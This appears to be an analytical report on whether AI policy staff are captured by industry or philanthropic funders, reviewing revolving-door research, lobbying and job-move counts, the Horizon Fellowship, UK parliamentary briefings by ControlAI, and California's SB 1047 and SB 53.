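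The same agency heads were also about 45% to 60% more likely to oversee unusually complex rules. Duchin and Wang suggest that some regulators build up "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and connections that become more valuable as the rules get harder to follow. Such a regulator would look strict and well informed while creating demand for their own advice. For example, someone who designs a complicated reporting system for AI incidents could later be paid well to explain it to AI companies.

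### When to expect favours and when to expect skill

These studies' findings conflict partly because they cover different jobs. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) notes that findings on whether the revolving door is desirable vary by agency.

Patent examiners can easily do favours for firms. One examiner decides each application, the supervisor's approval is mostly a formality, and the firm's name is on the cover sheet. A lenient decision pleases the firm and upsets nobody in particular, and years may pass before anyone can tell that the patent was weak.

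SEC trial lawyers have little room to do favours. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found that SEC staff work closely together and that several layers of officials review their work. Opposing lawyers also see how good they are. Cox and Thomas are more worried about the SEC's leaders, who set its priorities. Favours by leaders would be harder to detect, because nobody keeps a list of the subjects they chose not to pursue.

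Capture seems more likely when an official acting alone can help a possible employer, the help is hard to detect, and the employer values contacts. Skill should count for more when officials work in teams, outsiders can see the results, and employers want people who understand the rules. The same official can face both situations in one week. An SEC lawyer, for example, might go easy when choosing whom to investigate and then be very tough in court.

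### AI policy posts

Staff who test models at government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute most resemble patent examiners. These testers assess products made by companies that may want to hire them, and few people outside the companies know enough to check the testers' work. AI companies have been hiring quickly and can pay far more than a government. Patent examiners could also earn much more at the law firms, and they showed about twice as much favouritism in years when the job market was strong.

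There are also reasons to expect less favouritism at a testing institute than at the patent office. Model testers usually work in teams, and they could be embarrassed within weeks if a model they had called safe proved dangerous. They may also impress an AI company most by finding a flaw that its own staff had missed. The size of the effect at the patent office is therefore a poor guide to its likely size at a testing institute.

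Favouritism would also be harder to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's treatment of one firm with the same examiner's treatment of hundreds of others. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a tester might be happy to work for any of them. If the tester were slightly too generous to all of them, researchers would have no other companies for comparison.

Congressional aides rarely make decisions alone. They negotiate bills with other offices, and the text eventually becomes public. They have more freedom in earlier choices, such as which companies they meet and which options they include in the member's memo. These choices resemble the SEC's decisions about whom to investigate, where the evidence of leniency is stronger, but they leave even fewer records.

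AI policy also has few binding rules. An SEC lawyer can build a reputation by enforcing the law aggressively, but an AI official often has no law to enforce, which weakens the incentive to be tough. Favours are also easier to hide, because an official who asks a company for less than they could have breaks no rule, and outsiders have no standard for judging the request. These effects may not last, since an official who expects strict rules to arrive soon has a good reason to become an expert on them.

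Short posts probably increase the risk of capture in one way and reduce it in another. A fellow who spends a year in Congress has to think about the next job almost from the start. But a year allows little time to build contacts, and those contacts will soon fade, so an AI company that hires the fellow may be more interested in technical ability and a general understanding of Congress than in whom the fellow knows.

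Long bans on taking industry jobs would suit these posts poorly. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that even at the patent office such bans could deter talented applicants and remove a reason to work hard. A two-year ban after a one-year fellowship would put off many of the engineers Congress most needs. A testing institute could instead have a second team check a sample of its assessments, and keep staff off work involving any company they are discussing a job with.

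Lobbying records will not show how common these moves are. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of more than 15,000 senior federal officials, found that about 6.5% of those who left government registered as lobbyists, as did 19% of those who left the Office of the US Trade Representative. But a model tester who joins an AI company as a researcher does not have to register. To study testers the way Tabakovic and Wollmann studied patent examiners, someone would need to know who worked on each assessment, what was in the draft before the company saw it, and where each person went next.

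## Studies of industry and funder influence on AI policy

Researchers have studied influence on AI policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles, hearings and public comments, and counting lobbyists and job moves. Nobody has yet studied AI officials the way economists studied patent examiners. Most of what is known about philanthropic funders comes from journalists.

### Seventeen interviews

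Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for an early study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They asked what would count as capture of US AI policy, which companies were trying to influence it, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

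Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named industry's influence over academics, and nine named control over the information that reaches policymakers. Seven named cultural capture through status, and seven named influence over the media.

These numbers show which kinds of influence experts think of when asked, not how often each kind occurs. Lobbyists have to file reports, but an official who slowly comes to admire an AI company leaves no record, so experts may hear about cultural capture less often than it happens. Wei and colleagues asked only about industry, so the interviews can't show whether the experts also worried about philanthropic funders.

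### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that experts had put together and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

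Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the other 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is an accepted way to code texts, but with so little initial agreement, another team using the same list might have reached a very different total.

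The result also depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Some of the mechanisms also stretch the idea of capture. One is disregarding existing law, so a company that infringes copyright adds to the count even if no official helped it.

Ten cases of the revolving door bear most directly on insiders. Six were in the US, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, public officials owned part of a company while in office. This is a plain conflict of interest and more worrying than taking a job later, but the coding does not record what the officials did for those companies.

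Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot show any effect on regulation. They still call on policymakers to treat the extent of capture as an emergency, and they may be right, but their counts can't establish that it is one.

### Six Senate hearings

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies need the freedom to build it in line with American values.

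Senators sometimes dropped the industry's own caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Hearings come closer than interviews to showing influence as it happens, but similar wording does not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI "genie" was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. A senator may also repeat a company's claim because it is true, or because it is widely repeated in Washington.

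Of the 21 witnesses listed in the appendix to Leach's paper, nine worked for technology companies at the time. The other twelve included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Leach nevertheless writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and elsewhere puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen participants, which does not match the appendix.

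Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not think a pause was going to happen. Leach attributes this view to the industry's talk of inevitability. Yet Blumenthal worked with the Republican Josh Hawley on a plan to require companies to get licences for advanced AI, so accepting that AI was coming did not stop him from proposing strict rules.

### Comments to federal agencies

Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments when they plan a rule. If companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their submissions should contain more of it than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, then used language models to find the sources cited in the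 remaining 2,664 comments.

Businesses cited fewer sources in their public comments than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

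That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of the information that only companies have. An AI company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency that can't run those tests has to decide whether to believe it. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving some of the detailed argument to the associations.

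Organisations of all kinds cited their own work. Thirty-eight of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups, which outnumbered businesses. An official who relied on a few prolific commenters could therefore get a narrow view of the evidence even if none of them were companies.

Tran and colleagues do not know whether any of the comments changed an agency's mind. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that the binding text stayed the same in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court, so being cited in a final rule is weak evidence of influence.

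### Counting lobbyists and former officials

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. About 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who worked on these issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
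| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, and the tax software company Intuit had 51, more than Amazon. Many of these lobbyists were probably not trying to influence rules for frontier models.

The imbalance between interests is more informative than the total. Companies and their trade groups made up 82% of the pairings in 2025, so an aide who learns about AI from lobbyists will hear mostly from business. This is a good reason to worry about informational capture, especially in offices where nobody can check technical claims.

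Tanglis and O'Grady also say that the surge in lobbying has effectively throttled federal regulation. The lobbying counts can't show this, because companies hire lobbyists when they expect Congress to act. The surge could therefore be a result of the growing number of AI bills as well as a cause of their failure. Some clients may also have wanted government contracts or building permits rather than weaker rules.

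Counts of job moves have similar limits. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to AI industry companies by August 3. Nine days later, the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

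The group searched for former officials who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly to include chip makers, investors and consultants with AI clients. It did not report the total number of senior Biden officials, or how many went into banking, law or universities. The change of president also put political appointees out of work at a time when AI companies were hiring quickly.

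The Revolving Door Project openly aims to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, and it has profiled Dean Ball in a series called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration". This stance explains why the group presents each move as a purchase of influence, but it doesn't make the list wrong.

The list of 98 officials establishes exposure, meaning that these people had dealings with an interest that could have influenced them. The count would be the same whether 40 of them or none had gone easy on their future employers while in government, so it cannot establish capture. To test for capture, someone would have to compare what the officials decided before they left with the decisions of similar colleagues who went elsewhere.

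### Fellows funded by a foundation

Philanthropists can also gain influence by paying for people and research. The best-known example is the Horizon Fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

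In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group and had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. The three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on to lead on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

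Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained more narrowly that Horizon obscured where the money came from.

Other critics objected to the fellows' likely effect on the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would draw Congress away from biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. If she is right, this is agenda-setting by a foundation. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study named agenda-setting most often as a channel of company influence.

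Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. This addresses the worry that he would profit personally, but it means the causes he funds stand to gain if Anthropic does well.

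It is much less clear which policies would serve that interest. Raji thought licensing would entrench the leading AI companies, because few others could comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies most. Altman had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it. A fellow who helped draft a licensing bill might therefore have been serving the industry, restraining it, or doing what the senator asked for.

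The strongest evidence of an attempt to influence Congress is an email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a large think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. In April of that year, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the document was not final. The email shows that staffers received the proposal privately, where critics could not respond to it, but it doesn't show whether the proposal changed anyone's mind. When Alstott later testified about catastrophic risks, Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that Romney was already worried before he heard it.

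Later criticism came from the right and concerned a different policy, export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

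Many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do many people whose main concern is China's military, so Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The alleged influence also worked against a major AI company, since Banks's office had criticised Nvidia's dealings with China. Both sets of critics think the fellows matter, but they disagree about whom the fellows help.

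### What Horizon's rules cover

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

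Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon works independently of its donors and turns down money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government funding, according to the directory fundsforNGOs. That policy is stricter than that of the AAAS programme, whose AI cohort had technology companies among its sponsors.

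The call for 2027 Horizon fellows, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), says that fellows decide which hosts to pursue and that the host organisation supervises and directs all their work. Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee told Politico that their fellows worked under regular staff. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed by Horizon in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

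These rules make it hard for a donor to tell a fellow what to write, but they do less to prevent indirect influence. Fellows train together for about ten weeks, hear from the same guest speakers and join a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Zwetsloot described the main role of groups like Horizon as "cultural", meaning that they help technologists and officials understand each other. Friendships and shared training could also spread a common view of which risks are serious. However, some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, so the programme has not produced uniform opinions.

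Where fellows hope to work next could also influence them. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, which should reassure anyone who fears that fellows are trying to impress AI companies that might hire them. But Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of the think tanks that hire people with this background, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Zwetsloot used to work and to which it gave $97 million. A fellow who hopes to work at such a place has some reason to avoid annoying its main funder, just as a model tester has some reason to avoid annoying a possible employer.

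Outsiders also can't fully check who funds Horizon. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing based on tax filings, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both pass on money from donors whom those filings don't have to name. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by naming its large donors, including those who give through such funds.

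Critics of the industry also depend on foundations. Birhane's laboratory has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group, among others. As with Open Philanthropy and the fellows, these funders may have made research on corporate power more common, but nobody has shown that they changed its findings.

### If the fellows left

The best defence of Horizon is that Congress would depend even more on companies without it. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and said he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Some critics also blame the network's growth on the shortage of technical staff. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding, and a fellowship without corporate money meets part of that need.

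This is plausible, since fifteen fellows in congressional offices are very few compared with thousands of corporate lobbying assignments. Congressional aides who relied more on business groups also misjudged their constituents' views more, though the aides' own politics may have been the cause. A fellow who can read a technical paper should at least make an office harder to mislead.

But the argument shows only that fellows are better than nothing. Congress could pay for permanent experts, as it once did through the Office of Technology Assessment, or draw fellows from several programmes whose funders disagree. An office that relies on one fellow for all its technical advice may also come to depend on that person's view of which risks matter. No study has compared what offices do with and without a fellow.

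### Exposed or captured

There is strong evidence that AI policy staff are exposed to capture. Corporate lobbyists far outnumber lobbyists for other interests, many senior officials have gone to work for the companies, and one foundation has funded both congressional staff and many of the outside experts they consult. There is also reasonable evidence that senators repeat ideas the industry promotes, although they may have gotten those ideas elsewhere.

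The evidence that embedded staff have been captured is weak. No one has identified a group of AI policy staff whose decisions changed because of a company's or funder's influence. But nobody has looked in a way likely to find such a group, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Researchers detected favouritism at the patent office only once they could compare thousands of individual decisions. It would be surprising if AI policy had no favouritism, given the money at stake, but there is no good basis for estimating how much it has.

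A researcher could use Horizon's matching process to study how fellows affect the offices they join. Most fellows receive several offers, so each year some offices lose a fellow they wanted to another office. The researcher could compare these offices with the ones that got fellows, before and after the fellows arrive, looking at whom they meet, which risks their bills address, and whether they question what companies tell them. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that fellows probably choose the offices already most active on AI. It would also require the list of offers from Horizon and calendars from the offices.

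## Cases that test whether inside work narrows the options

Policy options can disappear from an official's work even when no company or funder wants them gone. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, saw this happen among officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists in the 1980s, noticed it happening to herself.

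### Vietnam and the nuclear strategists

In a 1968 Atlantic article, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson asked why so many intelligent officials went along with the war. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness trap". An official's main asset is a reputation for effectiveness, and arguing against the main line of policy weakens it. He wrote that the most ominous thing colleagues could whisper was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." Officials with doubts therefore kept quiet in important meetings, hoping to win on a later issue. They also avoided resigning in protest, since that would end their influence.

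Speaking up did not necessarily help. George Ball, the under secretary of state, regularly argued against escalation, but it continued, and colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. Thomson suspected that this suited everyone, because Ball had fought for his view and the others had given it a hearing.

These officials kept their doubts, so their vision had not narrowed. But their silence probably affected people who joined later and rarely heard anyone argue seriously for getting out. Thomson's article cannot show that louder dissent would have changed the policy, since President Johnson might have escalated anyway.

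Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) comes closer to describing narrowed vision. After a two-week workshop in 1984, she spent a year observing strategists at a defence studies centre. They treated her as ignorant when she asked questions in plain English, but began to take her seriously after she learned their vocabulary.

The vocabulary made some questions easier to ask and others much harder. One analysis concluded that the aggressor in a certain kind of nuclear attack would end up "worse off" because it would use more warheads than it destroyed. The calculation counted only weapons and left out the devastation of the other country. The word "peace" marked a speaker as a soft-headed activist, and the nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability". Eventually Cohn found that she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people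 they would kill.

This is one person's account of her own thinking, and she was critical of the strategists from the start. But she could compare her thinking before and after, and it changed even though she was trying not to let it. Someone who spends a year on reporting deadlines and the definition of a "covered model" might similarly stop asking whether companies should build the models at all.

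### How an untried option stays untried

Thomson and Cohn describe pressures on individuals. Across a whole field, the same pressures can keep a mistaken judgement alive:

1. Someone with experience says that officials will never accept a proposal.
2. Colleagues who want officials to take them seriously leave it out of their meetings and memos.
3. Officials rarely hear the proposal, so they neither accept nor reject it.
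4. The experienced person notices that nobody serious is proposing it, and becomes more confident that it is unrealistic.

The original judgement may be right. But the same steps would follow if it were wrong, so the proposal's continued absence is no evidence either way.

In *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, Segerie describes a joint submission that around ten civil society organisations were preparing for an international consultation. Most had publicly called for "red lines" for AI, and the text referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none. The organisers worried that officials who disagreed with a named risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA, Segerie's organisation, hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Segerie calls the organisers' decision defensible, and it may have been, but because the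 joint submission named no risks, they could not learn from it whether officials would have objected.

CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. Only 15 contained the word "superintelligence", and one contained "takeover". A reader who searched more broadly found that about 7% raised concerns about losing control of AI, so counting those two words understates the concern. Many of the other organisations probably care more about other issues, but an official reading the submissions could not tell them from organisations that shared the concern and kept quiet about it.

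Segerie also admits to a version of the effectiveness trap. International bodies invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious organisation, and he thinks they may stop inviting groups they see as advocates. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British campaign group, tested one of these judgements. It wanted lawmakers to sign a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction from AI. García Martínez, the group's policy adviser, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that people said at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

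Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About one in three of the parliamentarians she briefed signed.

Most had never considered the question. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using tools such as ChatGPT for simple tasks. She found that if she said AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask her to prove it. So she began with a 2023 statement on extinction risk and showed them that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had signed it.

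The group started with no parliamentary contacts and relied mostly on cold emails. It learned what lawmakers would sign by asking them, while people who presumably had better contacts had guessed wrong.

Support kept growing, and the campaign had 112 supporters by February 2026. Andrea (2026) reported in March that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and that about half of those briefed in the UK went on to support the campaign. By May 5 it had 125 supporters in the UK, 93 of them in Westminster. The pitch may have improved with practice, and introductions from supporters may have led to friendlier meetings. Each signature also made the next one safer, which would mean that part of what the sceptics saw as a fixed limit was lawmakers' reluctance to go first.

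### Comparison with other campaigns

To judge how impressive this was, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other UK campaigns. The comparison is not independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The two writers disclose these ties, and they made the test harder for ControlAI by choosing well-known, fairly successful campaigns.

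They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group. That depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Some of the campaigns sought something else entirely, such as pledges from voters or local councillors. For four that recruited MPs, the same figures give these rates:

| Campaign and launch year | What MPs supported | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
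|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (2005) | A motion for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |

On this count, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. But climate change and Europe were already major political issues when those campaigns began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI also had only about three people working on the UK parliament. Its record is very good for a small group with an unfamiliar subject, though not obviously exceptional.

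### What a signature is worth

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's strategy, draws a much larger conclusion in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). He argues that lawmakers care about extinction as soon as they hear about it, and that AI policy groups have wrongly treated persuasion as the hard part. In his view, the hard part is getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, and finding something they can do. He thinks the groups should stop talking about the Overton window until they have informed lawmakers.

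An MP risks little by signing the statement. As quoted under *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, it reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then states directly that superintelligent AI would compromise national security, and calls for the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign while asking a Labour government only to keep its promise.

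One commenter counted 35 of the 650 MPs among the signatories in February and looked up five at random. One had given a speech about superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing about AI or talked about topics such as deepfakes and data centres. The commenter also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of AI chatbots that same month. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many signatories have not made the issue a priority.

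Most signatories also have little power over government policy. Ministers generally cannot sign such statements, and lgonza's figures suggest that ControlAI has little access to them. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded AI-related meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI.

Some supporters have done more than sign. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Backbenchers can table amendments that have no prospect of passing, so this is evidence of commitment more than of feasibility.

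Alfour anticipates the objection that a signature is not regulation, and asks readers who think of it first to consider why they are looking for reasons to discount the result. The objection is right even if they may be looking for such reasons. The people who said lawmakers would never sign were wrong about that, but if they meant that no government would act, nobody has yet proved them wrong. Nobody recorded who said what, so we can't tell how many insiders made the mistake. Future campaigns could easily avoid this problem by asking advisers for a numerical forecast before the first meeting.

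### Who changed whom

Segerie and Alfour disagree about CeSIA's measure of success, which is how often official documents adopt its recommendations. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie relays Alfour's criticism that a high count can mean the world has shaped the adviser, even though the adviser believes the reverse. Officials mostly adopt wording that was already acceptable. An adviser who wants to see their words in print will gradually learn to offer such wording, which will raise their count while reducing their influence.

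Segerie takes this seriously, and some of his practice supports it. When he reassures an official in a note that a phrase is already in official use, he may help the official act, but the phrase would count toward his score even though he did not introduce it.

His best counterexample is a draft report on red lines at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The draft covered how people use AI but left out how AI systems themselves might behave, including loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on the missing topic, which went into the draft. If that account is right, CeSIA broadened what the report covered. Selection could still explain part of this result, since a group already writing about red lines was unusually open to the idea.

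CeSIA could settle much of this by keeping a record of everything it proposes, including what officials reject. For each adopted recommendation, it could note whether the same recommendation had appeared in an earlier official text. If nearly all of them had, or if CeSIA's proposals grew tamer each year as its success rate rose, Alfour would be right.

Segerie argues that outsiders who aim for a moratorium on advanced AI sometimes neglect modest measures that could pass, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting. An incident-reporting law would be much better than nothing. This criticism applies less to ControlAI's UK statement, which asks only for binding regulation, than to campaigns that will accept nothing short of a ban. Still, signing a statement about superintelligence does not teach a lawmaker the details that somebody has to work out, such as how many days a company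 should have to report an incident.

### An ambitious group in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), founded in 2023, tried to be both specific and ambitious. It drafted a model bill under which outside auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems and a new government office could block their release. It never had more than ten staff, but they held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, said three offices accepted edits that strengthened their bills, though he would not name the offices and none of the bills passed. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 because it had run out of money.

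Funders, like cautious advisers, can prevent a proposal from being tested. The group's donors stopped supporting it before Congress had considered its bill, so its closure is weak evidence that the cautious insiders were right about the bill's chances.

Green-Lowe said that CAIP's reputation among funders had quietly collapsed between 2024 and 2025, and that no funder gave him a specific criticism. He thought the deeper cause was that most grant-makers had backgrounds in research and so were more comfortable funding it. By his count, the main AI safety funders employed the equivalent of 19 researchers and five experts in political advocacy.

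He wanted the whole field to shift people from research to advocacy. He counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argued that research changes policy only if someone takes it to officials, so each extra researcher adds little when there are few advocates, just as a full-time surveyor adds little to a crew of two builders. He also listed 11 policies that academics had proposed and nobody had turned into detailed legislation. Segerie makes a similar argument and would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

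The count is rough because Green-Lowe classified people mainly by job title and left out CAIP's own ten staff. Including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1. More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure what one more advocate would achieve. A clumsy advocate can turn a party against an issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades, while a weak research paper usually just wastes money. Dean Ball doubts that governments are competent enough to regulate AI well this early, and anyone who agrees with him will not want more people pressing governments to try. Green-Lowe's argument depends on the field already knowing which policies would help.

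CAIP may also have been a weak example of advocacy. Funders often have private reasons for turning a group down and little incentive to publish them. Tristan Williams, a former employee whose account of the closure influenced *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, agrees that donors give too little to advocacy. But he acknowledges that CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early. People who knew the funders told him that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he came to give the problems more weight.

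CAIP also limited what it asked for. Green-Lowe said that when its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional aides, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. He guessed it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, or strong evidence that other powers would join, to bring a unilateral moratorium inside the Overton window. Senators Sanders and Hickenlooper have since publicly raised a pause and a ban on recursive self-improvement, ideas that would have ended a meeting in 2025.

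Even so, Green-Lowe is a poor example of narrowed vision, because he kept planning for a pause after he gave up demanding one. CAIP had tried the idea on its audience before dropping it, and it designed its bill to give the government the staff and AI chip data to impose a pause later. He had also predicted that a "warning shot" could suddenly change what Congress would consider.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

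Two California bills come closer to a before-and-after comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
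| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety plans | Developers must write, follow and publish them | The same, for large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly staff who work on safety |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a computing threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above the same computing threshold, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |

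Some of this looks like learning. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 follows it on all three. Wiener had also learned from the veto that Newsom would not sign the stricter duties in 2024, which nobody could have known for certain beforehand.

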